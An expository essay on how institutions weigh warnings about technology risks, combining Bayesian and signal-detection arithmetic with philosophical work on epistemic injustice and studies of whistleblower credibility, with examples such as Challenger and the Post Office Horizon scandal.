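# How credibility is allocated among people who warn about technology risks

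## What happens between a warning and a decision

When someone warns that a technology is dangerous, the people responsible for it must judge how far to believe the warning and whether to act on it. That judgement can fail at different points. On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned the managers who could stop the launch about the effect of cold on the rubber seals, but the managers cleared it. In Britain, the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers over shortfalls in their accounts, and for years it trusted the records of its Horizon computer system over their testimony. The researchers who showed in 2018 that commercial face-analysis software misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men worked outside the companies that sold it, and had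 no say in how the companies responded.

A warning here means a claim that a technology is causing or may cause harm, made to someone who can act on it. The warner is the person or group that makes the claim, such as an employee, a user, or an outside researcher. A routine fault report to the maker counts if it describes the product hurting someone, but a complaint to a friend who can do nothing about the problem does not. The hearer then forms a credibility judgement, an estimate of how likely the warner is to be right about the matter at hand. This estimate depends on the subject, since an engineer may deserve a great deal of belief about seals and very little about budgets.

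### From noticing to replying

*The Tornado Warning Process*, a review of research on American tornado warnings, describes a chain of steps from forecast and detection, through the decision to warn, to the public's response. Institutions act at some steps and individuals at others. A warning about a technology follows a similar path. Someone notices a problem, speaks about it, and reaches a listener. The listener believes the warning to some degree, and the institution decides what to do and replies.

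Many harms are hard to notice because they are spread so thinly that nobody sees more than a small part. A customer whose balance is wrong cannot open the records that would show a pattern across a thousand customers, and the staff who can open them may have no reason to look.

People who notice a problem do not always report it. Speaking up takes time, and they sometimes lose their jobs for it, while most of the benefit goes to other people. When several people notice the same problem, each may assume that another has already reported it. Some people do speak up but hedge so heavily that their warning loses much of its force.

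The warning must then reach someone who can act on it. It may instead go to a help-desk worker who has no power to act and closes the ticket as a user error. It may also change as it moves up the organization. An engineer writes that a part will crack, the supervisor reports that the engineer has concerns about the part, and the director hears that a few items remain open. Each rewording is defensible, but the director has heard no reason to stop the project. This loss of force between roles or levels is credibility attenuation.

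Hearers next decide how much to believe the speaker. They seldom have a record of how often the speaker has been right, so they rely on cues such as job title, manner of speaking, or how unwelcome the news is. Their estimate of the speaker's credibility can be too low for the evidence about the speaker (a credibility deficit) or too high (a credibility excess). An excess also does harm, for instance when a well-regarded expert's reassurance outweighs three good reports from junior staff.

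Finally, the institution decides what to do. A hearer who fully believes the warning may still conclude that it is not worth checking, or may have many other reports to handle. Even a sensible decision can go wrong if nobody tells the warner about it, because the warner then cannot correct a misunderstanding. Colleagues who see this happen learn that speaking up achieves little, so fewer people give warnings the following year. Nor does anyone record whether the warner was right, although the next hearer will need that record.

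Losses along such a chain compound. If each of the five steps lets through four in five true warnings, about a third get through all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If hearers believed every true warning that reached them and nothing else changed, that share would rise to 41%. On these figures, fairer credibility judgements are worthwhile, but they don't help with warnings that never reach the hearer.

### The arithmetic of acting on a warning

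The steps of belief and decision have an exact form, which is useful because it separates things that people in a meeting tend to run together. Start with the probability of the hazard before anyone speaks, and write it as odds: a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Bayes' rule then gives the effect of the warning:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of receiving this warning if the hazard is real, divided by the probability of receiving it if the hazard is not. Someone who would raise the alarm in 40 of every 100 cases with a real hazard, and in 2 of every 100 without one, has a ratio of 20. The hearer's view of the speaker's reliability affects the odds only through this ratio. A colleague who objects to almost every project will catch almost every hazard but has a ratio close to 1, so their objection barely changes the odds.

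Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* gives the short derivation that weather forecasters use to find how probable a bad event must be before protection is worthwhile. Protection costs C whether or not the event comes. Without protection, the event costs L, so with probability p the average cost of doing nothing is p × L. Acting is cheaper whenever p is greater than C divided by L. For a warning, C is the cost of the check and L is the loss that the check would avert. A check that finds only half of all real hazards averts only half the loss on average, so the threshold doubles.

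Suppose the prior probability of harm is 1%, and a check takes 1 unit of resources and would prevent a loss of 50 units. Checking is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is above 1/50, or 2%. Without a warning nobody should check, since the expected loss is only 0.5. Now suppose someone gives a warning with a likelihood ratio of 20. One hearer accepts that ratio, and another discounts it to 2.

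| | Ratio of 20 | Discounted to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1 to 99 | 1 to 99 |
| Posterior odds | 20 to 99 | 2 to 99 |
| Probability of the hazard | 16.8% | 1.98% |
| Expected loss without a check | 8.4 | 0.99 |
| Cost of a check | 1 | 1 |
| Decision | Investigate | Drop |

The hearer who drops the warning has done the arithmetic correctly, since 1.98% is below 2%, but has relied on a mistaken belief that probably nobody wrote down. The hearer believes this warner would raise a false alarm in one safe case out of five, when the true figure is one in fifty. If the ratio really is 20, acting on the warning is worth 7.4 units, but that belief makes dropping it look like a saving of 0.01.

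In the left-hand column, even a hearer who fully accepts the warner's reliability gives this hazard only a 17% chance of being real, and so thinks the warner is probably wrong. Checking is still right, because the threshold for checking is 2%. "Do I believe this?" is therefore a poor question for a manager to ask, since believing a warning ordinarily means thinking it more than 50% likely to be true.

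Thresholds that low are common. Richardson lists ratios of cost to loss from studies of real weather decisions: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. Richardson also sets out the model's limits. It assumes that every consequence can be expressed as a number and that the decision-maker cares only about the long-run average. A regulator who worries about a single catastrophe has reason to set a threshold below C/L.

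An institution can also act on a warning without checking it first. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer worked out two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Above the lower one a test is worthwhile, and above the higher one the doctor should treat without waiting for the test. The same reasoning applies to technologies. If stopping the hazard in the example costs 20 and the check is perfect, finding the hazard saves 30 instead of 50, so checking is worthwhile once the probability of the hazard exceeds 3.3%. Above 95%, the institution should stop the hazard without checking.

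### Misses, false alarms and rare hazards

Two mistakes are possible: a miss, in which nobody acts on a true warning, and a false alarm, in which someone warns of a hazard that is not there. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on electronic signals in the early 1950s, describes how the two trade off against each other. *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (Tanner and Swets, 1954) applied the theory to people trying to spot a flash of light against a lit background.

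The theory explains why the likelihood ratio is central. Tanner (1961), in *Physiological Implications of Psychophysical Data*, describes an ideal observer who must answer "yes" or "no" to whether a signal was present. Any observation x has one likelihood if there was a signal and another if there was only noise. If the observer wants to maximize the probability of a hit minus W times the probability of a false alarm, each observation that gets a "yes" adds to that score its likelihood under signal minus W times its likelihood under noise. The best policy is to say "yes" whenever this difference is positive, which happens when the ratio of the signal likelihood to the noise likelihood exceeds W, and nothing else about the observation affects the choice.

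*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) gives a formula for W, the cut-off that makes decisions most valuable on average. W is the prior odds against the condition, multiplied by the ratio of the stakes when the condition is absent to the stakes when it is present. In the worked example, the odds against are 99 to 1. A needless check wastes 1, and a check on a real hazard saves 49 (the loss of 50, less the cost of checking). The cut-off is therefore 99 × 1/49, or about 2.02. Any warner whose likelihood ratio is above 2.02 deserves a check, because their warning raises the probability of a hazard from 1% to above the 2% threshold.

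Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only better evidence can reduce both. Swets and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with mammograms. A radiologist who follows up whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5% might find 80 of every 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% might raise those figures to 95 and 50.

Because the hazard is rare, most warnings are false. Take 10,000 situations like the one in the example. The hazard is real in 100, and the warner speaks in 40 of those and stays silent in 60. In the 9,900 where there is no hazard, the warner speaks in 198. Of the 238 warnings, then, 198 are false. Checking all 238 costs 238 and averts losses of 2,000. But someone who audits the scheme by its substantiation rate, the share of investigated reports that prove correct, will see 17% and may well conclude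 that it wastes money.

Part of the trouble is that people use "false alarm rate" for both the share of safe cases that trigger an alarm and the share of alarms that prove false. For the warner in the example, the first is 2% and the second is 83%. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, use the second meaning and point out that warning whenever the probability passes 10% can produce a rate as high as 90% even if every forecast is sound.

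Swets and colleagues cite an estimate for a plastic explosives detector that the US Federal Aviation Administration was considering for luggage. It would have caught 95% of bombs and flagged 5% of harmless bags, which is a likelihood ratio of 19, almost the same as that of the warner above. In ordinary use it would still have produced about 5 million false alarms for every bomb, because bombs in luggage are far rarer than one in a hundred.

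People stop listening to warnings after too many false alarms. Swets and colleagues report that false cockpit alarms are so common that officials have asked whether one true alarm in 20 is enough to keep pilots responding quickly. Buyers of these systems still specified a high hit rate without mentioning false alarms. In 2012, three peace activists set off an alarm while breaking into Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant. Guards ignored it because hundreds of false alarms sounded there every month.

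Roulston and Smith ask whether people who give warnings should allow for hearers responding less as false alarms mount. In their version of the boy who cried wolf, six villagers each lose an hour worth $10 to protect three sheep worth $200 each. The cost-loss ratio is 0.1, so the boy was right to shout at a 10% chance of a wolf and the villagers were wrong to give up on him. But if false alarms do make people respond less, a higher threshold can save more sheep. In the simplest model, the share of people who comply equals the warning threshold and all forecast probabilities are equally common. The best threshold for a cheap precaution is then about 58%, however small the cost-loss ratio. The UK Met Office was using 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. The 58% figure depends heavily on the model's assumptions. When confident forecasts are rare and the public is very intolerant of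 false alarms, raising the threshold cuts costs by less than 5%, because few people would act on the warnings anyway.

The American tornado record shows that when forecasters raise their threshold for issuing a warning, they issue fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, analysed every warning from 1986 to 2016. The share of tornadoes warned of in advance rose from about a quarter at the start to about two-thirds by the early 2000s and stayed there for a decade. It then fell to about half from 2013 onwards, and false alarms fell as well. Using signal detection theory, Brooks and Correia found that forecasters' skill at telling dangerous storms from harmless ones had stayed roughly constant. Their threshold had risen, apparently in answer to demands for fewer false alarms after the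 deadly tornadoes of spring 2011. About three in four warnings were false at the time. At that rate, the theory predicts that each percentage point cut from the share of false warnings lowers the share of tornadoes warned of by about two points, and the data fit this prediction.

The explanation is inferred from the pattern of results, since nobody announced a new threshold. The agency also cut the usual length of a warning from 45 minutes to 30 in the same period, which accounts for some of the drop. Still, warnings for severe thunderstorms, where no one was pressing for fewer false alarms, changed little in 2012. An institution that asks its staff for fewer false alarms should also expect fewer warnings about real dangers.

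### Disbelief, a high threshold and an interest in not knowing

Warnings can be ignored for quite different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. These reasons look the same to the person who gave the warning, who sees only that nothing happens.

A hearer who disbelieves a warning gives it a low likelihood ratio, because they think the warner would have said the same thing if there were no hazard. More evidence about the hazard or the warner's reliability can change their mind. A hearer with a high threshold for acting may fully accept the warner's probability but reply that checking is too expensive or that the harm is too small to justify it.

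Laboratory experiments can separate a person's ability to detect a signal from their willingness to report it. Galanter (1978), in *Applications of Two-Parameter Decision Theories in Psychology*, describes experiments in which listeners are paid according to how accurately they report whether a faint sound was present. If a hit earns a dollar and a false alarm costs almost nothing, the listener says "yes" far more often, which increases both hits and false alarms. When the payments are reversed, both fall. The listener's hearing doesn't change, and the results lie along a single curve. An institution that stays silent may likewise be good at recognizing real dangers but have incentives against reporting them.

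Outside the laboratory, one can sometimes infer people's values from their decisions. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how sure we must be before accepting a claim depends on how bad a mistake would be. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) uses signal detection theory to run that argument in both directions, so that a known threshold and the base rate of the condition together limit what values the person who set the threshold could have held. Suppose that managers accept the 17% probability and still refuse a check that costs 1. They are acting as if averting the loss were worth less than 6. If they insure against the same accident for a loss of 50, a high threshold no longer explains the refusal.

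A manager may prefer not to know whether a warning is true, because in an organisation the person who decides does not always bear the loss or gain from learning the truth. Suppose a hazard would cause 50 units of loss, of which only 5 would fall on the manager in charge, while confirming the hazard would lose that manager 10 through recalls, missed deadlines and blame. If the probability that the hazard is real is p, the manager loses 5 × p on average by ignoring the warning and 1 + 10 × p by checking it, where the 1 is the loss from the check itself. Checking is worse for the manager at every probability, and the gap widens as p rises, so a more convincing warner gives this manager a stronger reason not to check.

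Better evidence would persuade a manager who merely doubted a warning, but it is useless or even counterproductive when the manager stands to lose by confirming it. Making the check free doesn't help either, because the manager would still lose by looking. The manager will keep refusing to look unless someone else makes the decision, or unless ignoring a warning that later proves true comes to hurt the manager more than confirming it would have.

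## Epistemic injustice and the discounting of warners

Hearers sometimes give a warning too little weight because of who brings it. The philosopher Miranda Fricker named this wrong testimonial injustice in her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*. The book's title is her broader term for every wrong done to people as knowers. Others had described testimonial injustice earlier. McWilliams, in *Testimonial Injustice and the Nature of Epistemic Injustice*, quotes the campaigner Sojourner Truth, who complained in 1867 that men "cannot bear that a woman should say anything about the man". In 1892 the educator Anna Julia Cooper called the Black woman the "one mute and voiceless note" of the South. Fricker added a narrow definition, which philosophers have debated since.

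### Fricker's account of the disbelieved speaker

The chapter *Testimonial Injustice* (Fricker, 2007) starts from a scene in the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé, Dickie, and her evidence is that Ripley has the rings Dickie promised never to take off. When she tells Dickie's father, Herbert Greenleaf, he replies: "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." Fricker thinks he may mean it kindly. The remark can work even if neither he nor Marge believes that women are irrational, as long as both know the stereotype. Fricker calls this identity power, the ability to control what people do by drawing on shared ideas about what groups such as women or working-class people are like.

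Fricker thinks prejudice works by slightly raising or lowering a hearer's estimate of a speaker's credibility, as an accent can. It rarely makes a hearer reject something obviously true. Occasionally, though, it lowers the estimate enough that the hearer disbelieves a speaker they would otherwise have believed, and so misses something worth knowing. In terms of Bayes' rule, the hearer has given the warning too low a likelihood ratio.

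Hearers have to generalize about people, because anyone who listens to a stranger must quickly judge whether the stranger is sincere and competent. Some generalizations, such as "family doctors know about medicine", are good guides. For Fricker, a generalization becomes a prejudice when the hearer holds on to it against the evidence, and the prejudices that concern her most also involve some ill feeling towards the group. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* includes an example that Fricker borrowed from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. Solomon grows up in a small rural community believing that women are bad at abstract thought, and nothing he sees there contradicts him. He is wrong but not irrational. If he still holds the belief after studying at university beside women who are plainly good at abstract thought, he is prejudiced.

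Testimonial injustice in its central form therefore requires a credibility deficit caused by prejudice about the speaker's social identity. Fricker imagines a philosopher who looks up a man she is talking to, finds his name on a university's medical pages, and so gives his views on ethics little weight. He is in fact an ethicist who works in a medical department. Fricker says that the philosopher has done him no injustice, even if her search was hopelessly careless, because a stupid mistake doesn't insult anyone as a knower.

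Fricker calls an injustice systematic when the prejudice behind it also holds the person back in almost every other part of life. Her main example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which an all-white jury in 1930s Alabama tries Tom Robinson, a Black man, for rape. The defence shows that the attacker led with the left fist and that Robinson's left arm is disabled, but the jury still convicts him. Fricker argues that the jurors really do disbelieve Robinson, rather than privately thinking him innocent. The prejudice that discredits him in court also blocks him in almost everything else he does.

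Fricker calls an injustice incidental when the prejudice behind it has little effect elsewhere. For example, referees at a science journal may dogmatically dislike a research method and mark down everyone who uses it. She also repeats an anecdote about a conference where research scientists, who were in the majority, regarded philosophers of science as out of touch and gave little weight to anything they said. Incidental injustices can still ruin someone's life if they keep happening in the work that matters most to that person.

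Of Fricker's examples, the conference is the closest to a technology warning, because the speaker is discredited for their job. The LibreTexts chapter *Epistemic Injustice* calls this role-based testimonial injustice and says it typically occurs where there is a difference in power between the people involved. On Fricker's definitions, managers who discount an engineer do the engineer an incidental injustice if they are prejudiced against engineers, and no injustice if they have made an honest mistake. Whether the Challenger engineers or the Post Office's branch managers suffered an injustice depends on the details of each case. An organization that wants to catch hazards has to look for honest mistakes as well as injustice, because both can cause it to miss a warning.

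Hermeneutical injustice, the other kind in Fricker's account, can harm people before they speak. It arises when a society lacks the concepts that some of its members need to make sense of their experiences. Women whose bosses harassed them had no name for it until women's groups compared experiences and developed the idea of sexual harassment. Women with post-partum depression were in the same position until doctors recognized the condition. No individual creates such a gap, but it harms some people far more than others and does not disadvantage a harasser at all. Hermeneutical injustice can also combine with prejudice. A woman trying to describe an experience that has no name may sound confused, and a doctor who already thinks little of women's testimony will believe her even less.

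Users who report a new kind of harm from a new kind of product may similarly struggle to find words for it. This is an injustice in Fricker's sense only if the words are missing because prejudice has kept people like them from helping to form shared concepts.

Fricker's remedy, as quoted in *Engaging Epistemically with the Other* (Carmona, 2022), is a virtue in the hearer. Hearers who suspect that prejudice has affected their judgement should raise the speaker's credibility to the level they would have given without it. If they can't tell what that level is, they should treat the judgement as more tentative or suspend it, and if they have to decide, they should look for more evidence. Correcting for familiar prejudices can become second nature. In the hermeneutical case, the virtuous hearer recognises that the speaker may be struggling because they lack a concept for what they are trying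 to say, and gives them extra credibility to compensate.

### Too much belief, and words that never arrive

Fricker thinks that believing someone too much does not normally wrong them as a knower. A family doctor whose patients ask specialist questions may find their trust a burden, but the trust does not insult the doctor. She allows one exception, for a man whose class and schooling bring him so much deference over the years that he becomes closed-minded. She also denies that credibility should be shared out fairly, like money, because there is no fixed supply of it. In her view, hearers should match their belief to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth.

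The philosopher José Medina replied in 2011 that this conclusion comes from looking at one conversation at a time. On his "proportional" view, what matters is how much authority people have relative to one another. Lackey quotes his reply in *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* and goes further, arguing that too much credibility can also do an immediate wrong. In her main example, male scientists work with equally able women. The men judge the women's reliability accurately and in line with the evidence, as Fricker asks. But each man, out of sexism, thinks he is more reliable than the women, so he never accepts a woman's report when it conflicts with his own opinion.

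People who overrate themselves only slightly can heavily discount someone who is just as reliable. Suppose a man and a woman each answer yes-or-no questions correctly nine times out of ten, independently of each other. When they disagree, and nothing else is known, each is equally likely to be right. But if he rates her accuracy at 90% and his own at 97%, he will put the chance that she is right at only 22%. A manager may discount an engineer's objection in the same way, even if the manager sincerely thinks highly of the engineer.

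Experts can also be given too much credibility. Lackey takes her example from Deborah Tuerkheimer's book on shaken baby syndrome. For years doctors testified in American courts that three symptoms (bleeding beneath the outer membrane around the brain, bleeding in the retina, and brain swelling) could come only from shaking, and that the last person to look after the baby while it was lucid must have done it. In 1996 a jury convicted Audrey Edmunds on that testimony, and she received an eighteen-year sentence. She had always denied the charge, nobody had seen her shake the baby, and there were no other signs of abuse. From 2001, research showed that illness could produce the same symptoms and that a baby could stay conscious for some time after an injury. Lackey accepts that expert testimony should weigh heavily, but in these trials nothing the accused said could count against it.

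Lackey also argues that credibility is scarce when someone's honesty is in question. Two people who disagree about whether a restaurant is open can both remain credible, since one of them has probably made a mistake. A mistake can't explain the disagreement when a woman reports a rape and the man says she agreed to it. Lara McLeod told American police that her sister's fiancé had raped her. The police believed him, and charged her with making a false report and her sister with obstructing justice. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, and the police now admit mistakes. Fricker describes Robinson's trial as a zero-sum contest between his word and that of the white girl who accused him, which is hard to reconcile with her view that there is enough credibility for everyone.

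Lackey also objects to simply matching belief to the evidence because people can avoid getting the evidence. She imagines that her daughter, who is supposed to make sure the cat is in every night, was too busy texting to check. The daughter sincerely believes that the cat is indoors, but her belief isn't justified, because she should have looked. Similarly, a man who refuses to read his female colleagues' work may have no evidence that they are good at it. Lackey's "Wide Norm" therefore requires hearers to assess everyone relevant, including themselves, using both the evidence they have and the evidence they should have.

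Her argument about the conceited scientists changes less than it may seem. The men's opinion of themselves doesn't fit the evidence either, so it already violates the rule of matching belief to evidence once that rule applies to everyone in the room. The argument about missing evidence matters more, because it means that a hearer's discount can fit everything the hearer knows and still be unreasonable.

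Kristie Dotson, a philosopher who writes on the silencing of Black women, described two ways in which a speaker's words may not reach a hearer at all, and McWilliams explains both. In testimonial quieting, the audience doesn't recognize the speaker as someone who could know anything about the subject, so the question of how far to believe her never comes up. In testimonial smothering, the speaker sees that her listeners won't understand part of her message and leaves it out. Smothering is harder for an organization to detect, because its files will contain only the cautious version of the warning, signed by the speaker.

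McWilliams also describes work on speech other than plain statements. Christopher Hookway pointed out that people contribute to an inquiry by asking questions and suggesting ideas, and that prejudice can keep others from taking these seriously. Quill Kukla gives the example of a female boss whose male staff hear her orders as requests, which they feel free to ignore. Both points apply to warnings, since a junior employee may well phrase a warning as a question ("has anyone tried this below freezing?").

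People can lose credibility because of the subject they raise. *A Tale of Two Injustices* (Davis 2021) describes a doctor, Preston, who starts telling colleagues what he has learned about fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition. Another doctor interrupts him, saying that those patients only want attention and that this is why the condition affects only women. The prejudice is against women, but it discredits Preston, who is a man. Davis calls this content-based testimonial injustice and contrasts it with the identity-based kind, as when a woman's own doctor won't believe that she is in pain. Either can happen without the other. A well-regarded engineer could face the content-based kind after reporting that a product fails mainly for people whom colleagues look down on, and a company that checked only whether it listened equally to men and women would not notice.

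### Correcting the hearer or changing the institution

Critics of Fricker's remedy doubt that hearers can carry it out. As Carmona summarizes their view, people find it hard to recognize their own unjust judgements and to correct them by the right amount.

Deciding how much to correct is less of a problem for warnings than for verdicts. In the earlier example, the hearer had wrongly cut a warner's likelihood ratio from 20 to 2. If the hearer only doubles it, to 4, the probability of the hazard is 3.9%, which is above the 2% threshold, so the check goes ahead. Correcting too much also does little harm. A check prompted by a warner whose word carries no information loses half a unit on average, whereas ignoring the good warner's report loses 7.4. Overcorrection is more serious for a jury, because believing the wrong witness can send an innocent person to prison.

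Carmona proposes that hearers talk to the speaker for longer. In her example, a physics teacher called Magan assumes that girls aren't interested in physics, and so has the impression that Neetu, the only girl in the class, hasn't grasped her group's project. Before marking her down, he asks her a question that only someone who understood the whole project could answer, and she answers it well. He didn't have to suspect himself of prejudice, since a careful marker would have asked anyway, and the question would also have exposed a judgement that was merely careless. A manager who asks a warner a few searching questions gets the same benefit and also learns something about the hazard.

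She also describes testimonial void, in which speakers wrong a listener by withholding information because they assume the listener could do nothing with it. In Franco's Spain, girls followed a separate curriculum that prepared them to be wives and mothers, and the resulting gaps in their education reinforced the low opinion of their abilities. Similarly, a company that keeps test results from junior staff can make their warnings vague and then discount them for being vague.

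Elizabeth Anderson, a political philosopher, argued in 2012 that some credibility deficits need institutional remedies because no individual hearer is at fault. Christman (2012), in *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson, “Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions”*, sets out three sources of such deficits, including unequal access to markers of credibility such as qualifications. Mary Jackson had to petition to attend classes at a whites-only school before she could qualify as an engineer at NASA. Until she qualified, an employer who trusted only qualified engineers would have discounted her even if he was not prejudiced himself.

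Another source is ethnocentrism, the habit of favouring one's own group. It can be malicious, but it also serves useful social purposes, and it does the most damage where segregation keeps groups apart. The remaining source is what Anderson calls shared reality bias, the tendency of people who spend a lot of time together to see the world alike. As McWilliams explains, what outsiders say may then make no sense to them. Asking them to be more alert doesn't help much, because they have no sign that anything is wrong. Anderson would rather change which people come into contact with each other.

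Fricker accepted in 2017 that testimonial injustice could have structural causes, but only where it kept people from speaking at all. When someone speaks and a hearer discounts their words, she said, the hearer is prejudiced and to blame. McWilliams doubts that this covers shared reality bias, because the people a hearer meets also shape the hearer's evidence, and it can be rational on that evidence to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves.

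Christman agrees with Anderson but argues that the dependence is mutual. Affirmative action in the United States was less effective because many white people did not see the point of it and resented it. Rules about whom to listen to will also be less effective if the staff who apply them think they are pointless.

He also raises a harder problem for hermeneutical injustice. When people say that society has no words for the harm they suffer, nobody can yet be sure whether they are right or pleading a special interest. His example is people who want a healthy limb amputated because it feels foreign to them. Whether a surgeon who refuses is failing to listen depends on how people eventually come to understand that wish. Someone who complains of a new harm from a technology may put a regulator in the same position. Listening sympathetically won't settle whether the harm is real, so the regulator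 has to investigate before it can tell an injustice from a mistake.

### Warnings that cross job boundaries

In *Whistleblowing as disclosure injustice*, Kenny and Batishcheva (2025) apply these ideas to the workplace. Using gender as their case, they ask whether some workers are less able than others to report wrongdoing effectively and safely because of who they are. Their term "disclosure injustice" covers differences in how credible people find whistleblowers and in how well the surrounding arrangements support them in coming forward, which roughly matches the division between Fricker and Anderson. They also find that what they call collective shields bring attention to speakers who would otherwise be exposed to reprisals, by making up for the credibility and support that a lone whistleblower lacks. On that view, a company that insists on dealing with each complainant separately removes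 the protection that its least credited staff rely on most.

Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, describes how software companies can discount warnings even when everyone means well. Companies divide authority by job, so they believe developers about code, product managers about customers, and lawyers about regulation. Gogoll calls this "broadly rational" because nobody has time to assess every claim from scratch. Problems arise when a warning involves more than one of these areas. A developer who says that a design for storing data puts vulnerable users' privacy at risk is making a claim about both software and people, but the company recognizes the developer's authority only on the software.

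Gogoll names four things that can then happen, which together make up credibility attenuation. Colleagues may reframe the warning as purely technical. They may pass it to the department that normally handles such things, without the technical detail that made the problem visible. They may treat it as overreach by someone speaking outside their field. Or the developer, expecting one of these responses, may say nothing.

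His example is an invented insurance company. Its data engineers build a system that combines customers' purchases, locations and credit scores into risk profiles for setting prices. One engineer notices a step that matches each address to census data about the surrounding block. The step feeds the neighbourhood's racial and economic make-up into the risk score, although race is not itself a variable. The actuaries know that the scores will set prices for health and life insurance. The lawyers know that many jurisdictions forbid pricing by race and that the law on stand-ins for race is unclear. The marketing staff know that the company advertises its fairness, and the managers know that they want to avoid such stand-ins, but nobody knows all of these facts.

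Suppose the engineer sees the problem anyway and says that the census data in effect encodes race or poverty. One reply is to ask for a disparate impact analysis, which compares how the prices affect different groups. Another is to pass the question to the legal department, which doesn't understand the step and advises the team to "proceed with caution". A third is that the team only builds the model and the actuaries decide how to use it. Gogoll links this last reply to a finding by Widder and Nafus (2023) that engineers who build one component of a system tend to assign responsibility for harm to another team. Two of the four forms of attenuation are missing from Gogoll's example, because nobody accuses the engineer of overreach and the engineer does speak up.

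The request for an analysis may be sensible, since a warning ought to prompt such checks and the result could prove the engineer right. The request weakens the warning only if nobody has agreed what result would lead the company to remove the step. Legal advice that no engineer can act on does more damage, because it lets everyone believe that somebody has dealt with the matter.

Gogoll adds a small formal model with invented numbers. A decision involves ten ethically relevant facts, each a link between how the software works and how people will use it. For six of them, someone in the company knows both halves of the link and so could recognize it. People recognize three, and one gets enough of a hearing to affect the decision, so the company misses 90%. Gogoll concludes that no single reform can close the gap. That is true of his numbers, but some reforms achieve more than others. If the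 other proportions stay the same, fixing attenuation, so that every recognized concern gets a proper hearing, raises the number that count from one to three. Teaching staff to recognize everything within their view raises it to two, and bringing all the relevant knowledge together raises it to between one and two. On these figures, fixing attenuation is the best place to start, though it would help little in a company where hardly anyone recognized a problem.

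In the model, a fact also becomes visible only if one person holds every piece of it, and in the insurance story nobody does. The engineer can see that the census data tracks race, but doesn't know what the law says or what the company has promised. Warners often have only part of the relevant knowledge. A hearer who finds the engineer less credible for not knowing the law is treating an incomplete warning as a weak one.

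### What researchers have measured

Philosophical examples show that a kind of discounting is possible, but not how common or how large it is. The measurements here come from research on related questions, and each needs some care to interpret.

Lackey reports an experiment by Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner (2002) in which white participants compared two college applicants, one Black and one white. One applicant had better school grades and the other had a better standardized test score, so they were about equally qualified overall. Participants who scored relatively high on a measure of prejudice gave more weight to whichever result favoured the white applicant. They could do this without saying anything false about either applicant.

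The experiment was about admissions, but anyone weighing a warning can do the same. A manager can ask a junior engineer for data or experience, whichever of the two the engineer lacks.

Lackey found that experiment in a 2014 review by Greenwald and Pettigrew, who concluded that discrimination in the United States comes more from people favouring their own group than from hostility to others. If the same is true of how people decide whom to believe, the reassurances that managers accept too easily from people like themselves deserve as much scrutiny as the warnings they reject.

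Whistleblower Network News' *Research points to gender disparities in whistleblower retaliation* covers four studies in which both men and women retaliated more against senior women who raised moral objections than against men of similar rank. The researchers think that people see someone who objects as putting their own interests first, which they expect less of women. This mechanism differs from the one Fricker describes, because people can punish a warner whom they believe completely. A manager who stands to lose if the hazard is confirmed has a motive to do so. The studies therefore don't show that anyone gave the women's claims less credence.

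Court results are an even less direct measure of whether whistleblowers are believed. In findings published by the University of Galway, Laura William reports that more than four in five whistleblowers who take legal action lose. Among those whose whistleblowing claim succeeds, 25% of women do not also obtain a finding that their dismissal was automatically unfair, compared with 7% of men. Prejudice among judges could produce this gap, but so could two other differences William found. Women more often combine the whistleblowing claim with a discrimination claim, and these mixed cases do much worse. Women are also more likely to represent themselves, perhaps because they can't afford a lawyer. Both differences arise before a judge hears the case, and they fit the part of disclosure injustice that concerns support better than the part that concerns credibility.

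### Telling a fair discount from a prejudiced one

The main objection to applying these theories in the workplace is that discounting people by role is often right. Someone who has spent twenty years on rubber seals usually knows more about them than someone in accounts, and a manager who ignored this would make worse decisions. Neither Fricker nor Gogoll denies this. Fricker thinks hearers need reliable generalizations about people, and Gogoll thinks companies need to divide up authority. So if managers believed one group less than another, that does not by itself show they were prejudiced, though other evidence can help to show it.

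It is fair to discount only the part of a warning that lies outside the speaker's field. The insurance engineer's warning contains a claim about what the pricing system does, a claim that neighbourhood data tracks race, and an implied claim that the company shouldn't price insurance this way. The engineer is the best available authority on the first claim, and anyone with the data can check the second. The lawyers and managers know more only about the third. A manager who says "you're not a lawyer" and then drops the whole warning is applying a fair doubt about the third claim to the other two.

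It also helps to ask what would have happened if someone else had said the same thing. In one of Davis's examples, a student who is the only woman and the only student of colour in her discussion group suggests several times that the group turn to page forty-five, and the others ignore or dismiss her. Ten minutes later a man proposes the same page and everyone turns to it. An experimenter can test this properly by sending many managers the same written warning under different names and job titles. The comparison must hold reliability constant, though, because if people with one job title really are right more often about the subject, believing them more may be fair. Lackey applies a version of this test to the shaken baby trials, asking what would have happened if someone as reliable as the doctors, but without the title of expert, had given the same testimony. She thinks the verdicts would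 almost certainly have been different.

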